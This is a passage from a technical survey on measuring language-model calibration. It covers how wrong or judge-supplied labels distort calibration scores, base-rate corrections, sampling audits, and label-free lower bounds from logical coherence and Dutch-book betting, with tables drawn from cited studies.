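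Wrong labels make a model look more accurate than it is when more than half of them fall on statements the model also got wrong. Random labeling errors rarely have this effect on a confident model, because most of its answers are right. But the effect can occur when the source of the labels tends to make the same mistakes as the model. The most obvious such source is a judge, a language model that supplies labels in place of people.

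*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones.

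A true/false statement has only one wrong answer, so when the model and the judge are both wrong, they agree and the model is marked correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Suppose the same correlation holds between a model that is wrong on 20% of statements and a judge that is wrong on 10%. The judge then errs on 23% of the model's mistakes, which raises measured accuracy, and on 7% of its correct answers, which lowers it. These effects nearly cancel, giving a measured accuracy of 79% when the real figure is 80%. If the errors were unrelated, measured accuracy would be 74%, while a strong enough correlation would push it above 80%.

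A model may also have learned a benchmark's incorrect labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and examined the items whose labels seemed wrong. One reward model, which scores answers, matched 78% of these labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

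Label errors also distort ranking measures such as AUROC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors unrelated to a model's confidence at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5, while errors related to it favour some confidence measures over others. Answer length can create this relationship. Length was a competitive measure of confidence under several automatic scoring methods, but it ranked last when a language model scored the answers.

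### How many labels are wrong

Errors of a few per cent are normal in widely used test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites audits which estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets, and that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

The closest audit for true/false statements is *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). It collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document that may or may not support it. People inspected the 344 statements on which at least one of four models had disputed the label with plausible reasoning. They judged 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) to be wrong and 159 statements (9.1%) to be ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements raised the share of supported statements from about 50% to 56%. That shift alone would give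 the two-answer model an ECE of 0.04. The same changes also moved one specialised fact-checking model from second place to fifth among nine.

These error rates are minimums, because nobody inspected the labels that all four models agreed with. Every correction therefore moved a label towards some model's answer. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of their comparison for this reason, but other models that make the same mistakes could still benefit from the corrections.

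Automated searches for wrong labels vary greatly in quality:

- *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a two-year human review of a set of scanned documents. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of test pages, where a standard automated method had estimated 2.0 to 6.0%. That method uses a model trained on the same labels, so it learns any error that is consistent.
- In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a cybersecurity audit flagged questions when at least half of the models chose the same unofficial answer. The official label was wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions and right for 65.4%.
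- Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, though GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts used to calculate this figure.

Someone has to establish the outcome of each forecasting question, and increasingly a model does this. Bosse and colleagues resolved their 1,499 questions with AI agents that searched the web. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. They report an error rate of 4.9%, slightly above 4% because their estimate allows for the small sample, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 9.8%. Two of the errors were wrong yes/no answers, one in each direction, and the other two were questions that the system should have cancelled.

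In the formula above, e is therefore closer to 3%. At that rate, events with a correct forecast of 0.02 would still appear to happen about 5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was both one of the forecasters and the main resolver, so it could misread a question the same way in both roles. But the resolver could look up the outcome, which probably limits these shared errors.

### Labels from a language-model judge

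An automated judge often errs more in one direction than the other. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 300 claims that an automatic verifier had compared with web pages. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic verifier rejected 606 claims, of which 284 contradicted the guidelines and 235 were consistent with them.

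Such errors can change the base rate a lot. In Amatya and colleagues' data, one model's biographies averaged 12.0 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims, a base rate of 44%. If people confirmed the verdicts on all these claims at the rates above, the real base rate would be about 62%. This estimate is rough because the checked claims came from several models and the two people agreed on only 78% of them.

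#### Correcting the base rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true statements that it labels true, and its specificity is the share of false statements that it labels false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 20% of statements are true, this judge labels 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of them true. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is, reverses this calculation:

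base rate = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, the correct value.

An evaluator needs some statements labelled by both people and the judge to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues show that this sample can have a different base rate from the test set, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both (the label shift assumption).

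The correction is imprecise. With 1,000 judged statements and a human-labelled sample of 100 true and 100 false ones, the formula gives a standard error of 0.067 for the corrected base rate. Using only human labels for 200 statements chosen at random from the test set would give a standard error of 0.028. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge equally accurate on true and false statements must be right more than 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough.

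Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 also magnifies any error in the observed share, and the divisor can differ between the models under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge's divisor on biology questions was 0.382 when it assessed one model's answers and 0.094 when it assessed another's. Applying the same correction to both models can reverse their ranking.

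Specificity matters most when few statements are true. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 at deciding whether pairs of review comments were similar. If a judge with these rates labelled a set in which 2% of statements are true, 64% of its "true" labels would be wrong. If it labelled less than 3.2% of the statements in a set true, the corrected base rate would be negative. Evaluators usually replace negative values with zero, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this makes estimates too high on average when prevalence is 5% or less and specificity is 95% or less.

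#### Why the calibration curve stays wrong

Measured calibration depends on which statements have wrong labels, and that can't be determined from a correct base rate. Suppose two judges label the two-answer model's set of 1,000 statements, of which 200 are true. Both have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so both label 42% of the statements true, and correcting for these error rates gives a base rate of 20% in both cases. The first judge's errors are unrelated to the model's credences. The second wrongly accepts 75% of the false statements to which the model gives a credence of 0.8, but only 19% of the other false statements.

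| Credence | Really true | Labelled true by the first judge | Labelled true by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.335 | 0.229 |
| ECE | 0.192 | 0.156 | 0.028 |

With the first judge, the model seems overconfident in both directions, although both of its credences are actually too high. With the second judge, it seems almost perfectly calibrated.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula separately at each credence corrects the first judge's figures, 0.60 and 0.335, to exactly the real shares, 0.50 and 0.059. Hanada and Futami build a corrected ECE on this principle. The log-odds shift from 42% to 20% instead gives 0.34 and 0.15. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same at every credence, and the second judge's are not. For that judge the formula gives 0.875 and −0.12. A share can't be negative, so the second figure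 shows that something is wrong, but a milder overlap between the judge's errors and the model's would not produce an impossible value.

If the error rates differ, the evaluator can estimate them separately for each bin. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of correction needs only a bin's average error rate, which is much easier to find than the individual wrong labels.

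Hanada and Futami's method can also estimate error rates without human labels, by comparing the answers of three or more annotators. It assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the true label and the credence. The shared errors that Hossain and colleagues found make this assumption doubtful for a panel of language models. Shared errors also make majority voting less reliable. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of statements when their errors are independent, but on 10% when they always err together.

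Recalibrating a model on labels with uncorrected errors can make its calibration worse. On an income dataset, Hanada and Futami simulated annotators who made errors and fitted a standard recalibration to their labels. ECE against the original labels rose from 0.066 to 0.123, while a version of the same method that corrected for label errors lowered it to 0.024. On a medical dataset, however, one corrected method raised ECE slightly.

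#### Keeping only the confident labels

One possible remedy is to discard labels the judge is unsure about, but this depends on the judge's own calibration. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had GPT-5-nano rate whether sentences from US central bank minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. They then estimated how strongly the policy stance followed changes in consumer prices.

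| Labels | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.0855 |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 |
| GPT-5-nano, only sentences with confidence above 90 | 0.0261 |

Using the model's labels cut the estimate almost in half, and adding the confidence filter cut it almost in half again. For a binary label with errors unrelated to prices, the slope is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a judge with a 22% error rate in each direction would cause a drop the size of the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the second drop to miscalibrated confidence, but it is harder to interpret because the filter also changed which sentences entered the analysis and the regression covers only 37 documents.

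In their wider test, on 14 social science measures, GPT-5-mini's ratings followed the human ones most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.605, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.466. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a constant to the confidence, brought calibration errors below 0.05. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because, they argue, Platt scaling pushes confidences towards the base rate. But Platt scaling has clearly better Brier scores in their results, so it doesn't seem to have lost useful information.

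Filtering a true/false test also leaves statements that are easy for the judge and probably easy for the tested model too, so they provide little evidence about the model's calibration on hard statements.

### When informed people disagree

Some labels are uncertain because the statement has no settled answer. ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, has 100 human labels for each item, each chosen from three options. In Li and colleagues' sample from this dataset, the median entropy of an item's labels was 1.11 bits. This is close to the entropy of a 70/20/10 split (1.16 bits), so people disagreed substantially on a typical item.

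The choice between majority labels and the distribution of human labels as the target can reverse a result. Suppose 60 of 100 people call each statement in a group true. The majority label is then "true" for every statement, so a model that assigns each a probability of 0.6 is underconfident by 0.4, and a model that assigns 1 is calibrated. If the target is instead the share of people who said "true", the first model is calibrated and the second is overconfident by 0.4.

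The right target depends on why people disagree. If they disagree about whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the statement is still false and the distribution measures only how common the mistake is, so an evaluator should look up the answer. Disagreement about whether Canberra is a large city comes from what people mean by "large", which no record will settle. A credence of 0.6 can then reasonably mean that about 60% of people would agree, but the prompt should ask for that. Otherwise a model that answers 1 may just be using a lower threshold for "large".

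A stricter test is also possible, comparing the model's probability for each statement with the share of people who accept it. Suppose 90% of people accept half of the statements and 30% accept the other half, and a model answers 0.6 to all of them. Its ECE is zero, because people accept 60% on average, but it is off by 0.3 on every statement. This comparison needs many labels per statement. For a statement that 60% of people accept, the standard error of the observed share is 0.05 with 100 people and 0.22 with five.

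The third option is to exclude disputed statements, as Seo and colleagues did. One of these statements refers to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, where the document says "United", so the right label depends on whether the reader may use outside knowledge. On the excluded statements, most models scored far worse than on the rest, and OpenAI's o1 did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect that this is because the benchmarks label ambiguous cases by different conventions. The selection also lowers the scores, because a statement could be excluded only if a model had disagreed with its label.

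Excluding disputed statements is reasonable when the aim is to test knowledge of settled facts. But it removes statements for which a middling credence would often be appropriate, so it can favour a model that always answers near 0 or 1. People who haven't seen the tested model's answers should decide what to exclude, and the report should give the number of excluded statements and the model's average credence on them.

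### Auditing a sample

Few evaluators can recheck every label. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, carefully resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so resolving all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Rechecking a sample is enough if the evaluator records each statement's probability of being selected.

1. Divide the statements into groups by label and by whether the model's credence agrees with the label. With a wide range of credences, separate the most confident misses from the rest.
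2. Check a larger fraction of the confident misses and of the rarer label, but check some statements from every group.
3. Hide the original label and the model's answer from the checkers, have two people judge each statement, and let them answer "can't tell".
4. Multiply the errors found in each group by the size of the group divided by the number checked.

For example, an evaluator audits 240 labels from the two-answer model's set, in which 200 of the 1,000 statements carry the label "true".

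| Label | Credence | Statements | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| False | 0.8 | 160 | 80 | 12 | 24 |
| True | 0.8 | 160 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| False | 0.2 | 640 | 80 | 1 | 8 |

The checkers found errors in 10% of the labels they examined, but an estimated 46 labels in the whole set (4.6%) are wrong. After correction, 180 of the 320 statements with a credence of 0.8 (56%) and 38 of the 680 with a credence of 0.2 (5.6%) are true. The ECE falls from 0.192 to 0.174, so wrong labels account for little of it.

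If the evaluator had corrected only the misses, every change would have moved a label towards the model's answer, and the share at 0.8 would have been 57.5%. The bias is small here because the checkers found few errors among the other labels. It would be large if the labels came from a judge that made the same mistakes as the model, because those errors all occur where the label and the model agree.

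*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for dividing checks among groups. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to the group's size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the expected share of wrong labels, with a minimum for every group. For the 240 checks above, this gives roughly 24, 80, 35 and 100. The largest group needs many checks despite its low error rate, because each error found there represents eight statements in the table.

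Lin and colleagues update these numbers as results come in. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, their method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an existing method that also lets the auditor stop at any time. The reduction may be smaller for a calibration test, which needs a separate error rate for each range of credences.

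## Testing calibration without labels through logical consistency

Labels take work to check, and open forecasting questions don't have any yet. An evaluator can still prove some calibration errors without labels, because answers to logically related questions must be consistent with each other. But consistent answers don't prove that a model is calibrated.

Whatever credences a model assigns to 1,000 unrelated statements, some set of labels would make them calibrated, namely one in which 80% of the statements with a credence of 0.8 are true, 30% of those with a credence of 0.3 are true, and so on. Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that answers to a single question can refute calibration only if logic alone settles the question. For example, "Canberra either is or isn't the capital of Australia" is true by logic, so an evaluator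 can tell that a credence of 0.9 in it is 0.1 too low without looking anything up.

An evaluator can also check whether a model's answers to related questions are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. But a coherent model can still be badly miscalibrated. For example, a model that gives 0.99 to every false statement and 0.01 to every true one is coherent, as long as it gives each statement's negation the remaining probability.

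Comparing a model's credences in statements and their denials can reveal a preference for "yes", but not a base-rate artifact or overconfidence that affects both equally. If the two-answer model and the overconfident model from the earlier examples give each denial one minus the credence they give the statement, every pair sums to 1, whatever the base rate.

Larger sets of questions can expose overconfidence too. Suppose the right credences for three mutually exclusive options are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model doubles all the log-odds. Its credences are then 0.5, 0.155 and 0.059, which sum to 0.71 instead of 1.

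### A lower bound from averages

Suppose a model gives an average credence of 0.8 to a set of statements and also 0.8 to their denials. A calibrated model's mean credence equals the base rate. If a share π of the statements is true, then 1 − π of the denials are, so the two averages are wrong by

|0.8 − π| and |0.8 − (1 − π)|

These errors add up to at least 0.6 for any value of π, so their mean is at least 0.3. If 80% of the statements are true, the errors are 0 and 0.6. If half are true, both errors are 0.3. In general, the mean error is at least half the distance between 1 and the average sum of a pair. ECE is never smaller than the error in the average, so the same bound applies to the mean of the two ECEs.

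The yes-biased model's credences in a statement and its denial sum to 1.27, which gives a bound of about 0.136. On the set with 70% true statements, its credences average 0.70 for the statements, which matches the share that are true, and 0.57 for the denials, of which only 30% are true. The errors are 0 and 0.27, so the mean error is 0.136, equal to the bound. The mean error can also be larger than the bound. With 20% true statements, the pairs still sum to 1.27, so the bound doesn't change, but the mean error is 0.204.

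Other logical relations work the same way. An event can't be more probable than one it implies. In Kato's example, credences average 0.8 in the narrower event and 0.2 in the broader one, so the mean error is again at least 0.3. If exactly one of three options is true and the credences in them sum to 1.14 on average, the mean error per option is at least 0.14/3, or 0.047.

Errors that cancel out don't show up in averages. If the word "not" doesn't affect the two-answer model's credences, so that both sentences in a pair get the same credence, the bound from averages is zero on a balanced set. But the model is still wrong about every denial, which a better test can prove.

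### A bettor who assumes the worst

Kato's test uses a model's credences as betting prices for pairs of sentences in which exactly one sentence is true. A bet on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and a bettor may buy or sell up to half a unit of each bet at the model's credence. If the model's credence in both sentences is 0.8, the bettor sells half a unit of each bet and collects 0.8. The bettor then pays out 0.5 whichever sentence is true, and keeps 0.3. Philosophers call such a guaranteed profit a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that a set of credences allows one if and only if it is incoherent.

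The bets test calibration if the stake on each sentence depends only on the model's credence in that sentence. If the credences are calibrated, sentences priced at 0.8 pay out 80% of the time, so the bettor can't expect to make money. Because the bettor doesn't know the labels, they score each pair by the outcome that is worst for the chosen bets. If the average profit is still positive, the credences are miscalibrated by at least that amount. Kato also proves that this bound can't be improved. When the answers take finitely many values, the best average profit equals the smallest calibration error under any possible set of labels.

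The bettor sells at 0.8 and buys at 0.2 against the model that overlooks "not", earning 0.3 on every pair. This equals the model's true calibration error on a balanced set, where the ECE is zero for the statements and 0.6 for the denials.

Averaging how far each pair is from summing to 1, without the betting, can overstate how much miscalibration the answers prove. In Kato's example, a model gives four pairs of answers equally often.

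| Credence in "A" | Credence in "not A" | Sum | Half the distance from 1 | Worst-case profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.1875 (3/16) | 0.0625 (1/16) |

The credences in the top two rows are incoherent but may be perfectly calibrated. If A is false in the first row and true in the second, the credences in "A" are exactly right. "Not A" gets 0.5 in both rows and is true in one of them, so it is also calibrated. The bettor would like to buy "not A" in the first row and sell it in the second, but the price is 0.5 in both, so the stake has to be the same. In the other two rows the prices differ, and the bettor earns 0.125.

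So the average incoherence is 3/16, but from the answers alone we can prove only that the ordinary calibration error is at least 1/16. 3/16 is a valid lower bound for a stricter standard, in which the evaluator groups the pairs by both answers together and checks the frequencies within each group.

Two weather forecasters can both be calibrated in the ordinary sense and still disagree nearly every day, for example if one uses radar and the other knows only the season. This weakens an argument in *ConTestS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024), which computes the probability of two neighbouring words in two ways, by predicting either word first. The results should be equal, and *ConTestS* concludes that if they differ, at least one is miscalibrated. That is true if they differ on average, but differences on individual texts show miscalibration only under the stricter standard.

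#### Which answer is wrong

A bound applies to the set of questions as a whole. When "A" and "not A" both get 0.8, the credences in "A" might be perfect and those in "not A" too high by 0.6, or the reverse. Kato proves that, without further assumptions, answers to other questions can never establish an error above zero for a single open question. The evaluator can conclude only that at least one question in the set has an ECE at or above the bound. To identify which one, the evaluator needs some labels or an outside assumption, such as that a second model's answers are calibrated.

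#### Why rounding matters

Suppose a model answers (0, 0.499) to half the pairs and (1, 0.501) to the rest. The bettor can tell the two kinds of pair apart by the price of "not A", so the provable error is just over 0.25. If the prices are rounded to two decimals, both become 0.50 and the provable error drops to zero. The evaluator therefore reports either a large error or none depending on a difference of 0.002 in the model's output.

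Kato solves this by limiting how quickly the stake can change with the price. If the stake ranges from −1 to 1 and can change by at most twice the change in price, the bound in this example is about 0.0005, and it grows smoothly as the two prices move apart. The limited bound is positive whenever the exact bound is, but it can be far smaller. Kato shows that every stable bound has this drawback.

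### Seven bounds on real predictors

Kato tested the method on four predictors in a preregistered study. Two of them, TypeSafe's commercial model Jev and the open model Eikos-4B, were typed-decision models. These models return a probability for a yes/no question, or for each option in a list, instead of text, and software can act on these probabilities directly. The other two were Qwen3.5-4B, the language model on which Eikos is based, and DeBERTa, a smaller classifier.

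Each predictor sorted news articles (AG News) into four categories and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) into 14. For every text, Kato asked which category applied and, separately for each category, whether the text belonged to it and whether it did not. The encyclopedia set also had five questions about combinations of categories.

The bettor had to choose the stakes for each text before seeing the predictor's answers to it, which is essential for a correct bound. In simulations of an example where the correct bound was zero, a bettor who chose stakes after seeing the answers got a positive bound in all 1,000 runs. Replacing each loss with zero also gave a positive bound in every run.

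To allow for chance, Kato gave the bettor an imaginary starting capital of 1 and tested whether the average profit exceeded a given value, such as 0.03. If the average profit didn't exceed that value, the chance of the capital ever reaching 140 would be at most 1 in 140. The reported bound is the largest value for which the capital reached 140. With seven bounds, the chance that any of them is too high is at most 7 in 140, or 5%.

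| Predictor | News: proven error | News: estimate with labels | Encyclopedia: proven error | Encyclopedia: estimate with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | 0.059 | – | – |
| Eikos | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.050 |

All seven bounds are positive, and each became positive after 170 to 1,580 texts. Jev has no result for the encyclopedia entries because its pilot on 200 texts didn't meet the criterion for continuing. The bounds are between about half and nine-tenths of the estimates made with labels, which average the ECEs of the individual questions. That is a lot for a method that uses no labels, but the predictors were answering several versions of the same question, so there were many chances for contradictions. In a test set of unrelated facts, the only contradictions to check for are between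 each statement and its denial.

Kato got similar results from a much simpler test, which keeps the stakes independent of the credences and so tests only the averages. The bound was slightly higher in five of the seven cases, by at most 0.008, and clearly lower only for DeBERTa on the news articles (0.061 instead of 0.070). Comparing average sums is therefore a reasonable place to start, and an evaluator can do it in a spreadsheet.

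The rounding problem also appears in real data with DeBERTa. It gave nearly every text a different number, so a bettor with unlimited stakes could recognise each text by its number. On the encyclopedia entries, the exact lower bound calculated from the sample was 0.052, more than the error of 0.050 estimated with labels. A valid lower bound can't exceed the true error, so the calculation had probably fitted noise in the sample.

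#### What can mislead the test

The bounds are valid only if the logical relations the evaluator assumes are true. In an example from Kato, exactly one of three categories applies, but the evaluator asks about only two and assumes that one of them must be right. The bound then wrongly gives a perfectly calibrated predictor an error of at least 0.2. Leaving out a doubtful relation is safe, because it can only lower the bound.

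The bound also doesn't track changes in the true calibration error. In one of Kato's simulations, the distribution of answers stayed the same while the relation between answers and labels changed twice. The true calibration error went from 0.310 to 0.250 and then to 0.450, but the bound stayed the same.

### A battery of ten questions

Li and colleagues wanted to know how coherent Jev is compared with an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's developer says it was trained to make calibrated decisions but doesn't guarantee that its answers to separate questions will be consistent with each other.

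The 160 test items are 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and 60 biomedical research questions. Each item has three possible labels, and exactly one applies. For each label X, each model answered three separate questions: whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. The first two questions form a negation pair, which gives 480 pairs across all items. A tenth question, also answered separately, asked which label applies.

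| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Least mean calibration error | 0.027 | 0.132 | 0.027 |

The last row isn't in the paper. It applies the bound from averages, which is half the distance between the average sum and 1. By that measure, Jev and Qwen's stated probabilities are equally bad, although Qwen's individual pairs are about twice as incoherent. Qwen's errors go in both directions, so most of them cancel in the average. Qwen also gave only eight distinct values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of its answers.

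#### The controls

A difference in coherence between two models can have uninteresting causes, and Li and colleagues checked four of them.

- **Confidence.** A model that answers near 0 or 1 has less room to contradict itself. They therefore compared only the pairs in which both models gave the plain statement a similar probability, within 0.10.
- **Readout.** The way of extracting probabilities from Qwen could be at fault, so they used both token probabilities and stated ones.
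- **Double negation.** Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express falsity, so "not contradiction" is easy to misread. They repeated the comparison without these labels.
- **Repeat noise.** Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests. They asked everything twice and calculated the deviation that such noise would cause in a coherent model, which was 0.013.

| Comparison | Pairs | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities |
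|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 480 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Similar probability for the statement | 253 | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| Without double negation | 320 | 0.057 | 0.385 |
| Jev's two answers averaged | 480 | 0.063 | 0.293 |

None of this removes the difference, and leaving out the double negatives widens it. Jev's deviation is about five times what noise would produce, so Jev isn't coherent either.

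Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases as a control, so part of the deviation may come from small changes in wording rather than from logical inconsistency. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the sums of its negation pairs differed from 1.

#### Finding the question form at fault

Three mutually exclusive labels can show which answer is wrong, which a negation pair can't do. Exactly one label applies to each item, so even without knowing which one, we know that "is it X?" has a base rate of exactly one third across the three labels and "is it not X?" has a base rate of two thirds.

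| Average credence minus base rate | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it X?" | +0.047 | −0.095 |
| "Is it not X?" | +0.007 | −0.169 |
| "Is it Y or Z?" | −0.043 | −0.232 |

Jev's answers to "is it not X?" are nearly right on average. Its main error in the negation pairs is giving single labels too much probability, on average 0.38 instead of 0.33, so the three probabilities sum to 1.14. A calibration test of the question "which label applies?" would miss this error, because Jev's answers to that question always sum to 1.

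Qwen's token probabilities are too low for all three forms, which also helps to explain its gap of 0.293. If Qwen ignored the word "not", it would often answer "yes" to both sentences, but it did so in only four pairs. Overconfidence doesn't explain the low probabilities either, because it would tend to raise the credences in complements while lowering those in single labels. A bias towards "no" fits better, but it isn't constant, and it is strongest for "Y or Z", which contains no negation.

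The comparison covers one language model with its reasoning mode switched off. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to 1 almost perfectly. They also point out that coherence guarantees little, because a model that always answers one third to "is it X?" and two thirds to the complement passes every check even though its answers carry no information about the items.

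### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Researchers first used such checks on forecasts because the outcomes weren't known yet. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed them for any task where people can't tell whether answers are correct but can tell whether they are consistent. For forecasting, they tested two OpenAI models on 380 questions, with 1,220 versions in total. Each check has a violation score from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

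| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its denial sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule holds | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was more consistent on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's violations on the negation check fell to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose to 17.3% and those on Bayes' rule to 68.6%. Reducing one kind of inconsistency evidently didn't make the model's beliefs more consistent in general.

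In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended this to ten checks. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market that uses logarithmic scoring. This measure penalises inconsistencies more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) for a statement and its negation both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the first pair scores about 0.01 and the second about 0.06. To test whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate, they correlated the inconsistency of various forecasters with their Brier scores on questions with known outcomes.

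| Check | Correlation, prediction-platform questions | Correlation, questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The correlation was strongest for the conditional probability check and negative for the negation check on the news questions. A likely reason is that some checks are too easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues note that always answering 0.5 satisfies the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

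These correlations come from a small group of forecasters based on eight models, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. General ability probably explains part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But it may not explain all of it, since the forecasters' error rates on MMLU correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets.

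In a later study, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, divided into four ranges. The questions covered every combination of one, two or three ranges, 14 in all. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.400 and 0.383, which sum to 0.783, but gave the two together 0.817. A trader with a total stake of 1 could buy a third of a unit of each range, sell a third of a unit of the combination and earn 0.011 whatever the stock did.

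The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. However, the Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns followed a normal distribution, always predicting each event's long-run frequency would score about 0.205. Little else could be known about the next day, so the Brier scores may mostly reflect how far each model's probabilities were from those frequencies, and such errors also cause incoherence. The correlation could be weaker for questions where knowledge matters more.

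Andrews and Sarkar also found that coherence depends heavily on the prompt. Adding irrelevant details could make the guaranteed profit ten times as large, which could change the ranking of two models if they were given different prompts.

Larger models don't always do better, either. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested models trained only to predict text. One check was whether a model that accepts "a golden retriever is a dog" also accepts "a golden retriever is a mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, satisfied such implications better than chance in 79.7% of cases, while the 12-billion-parameter model did so in 45.2%. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The larger models gave relatively more probability to the specific word, "dog", which may be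 the more natural way to finish the sentence.

#### Making a model consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent would improve them, as it might if inconsistency goes with inaccuracy. Their system asked the model several related questions and replaced its answers with nearby consistent ones. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

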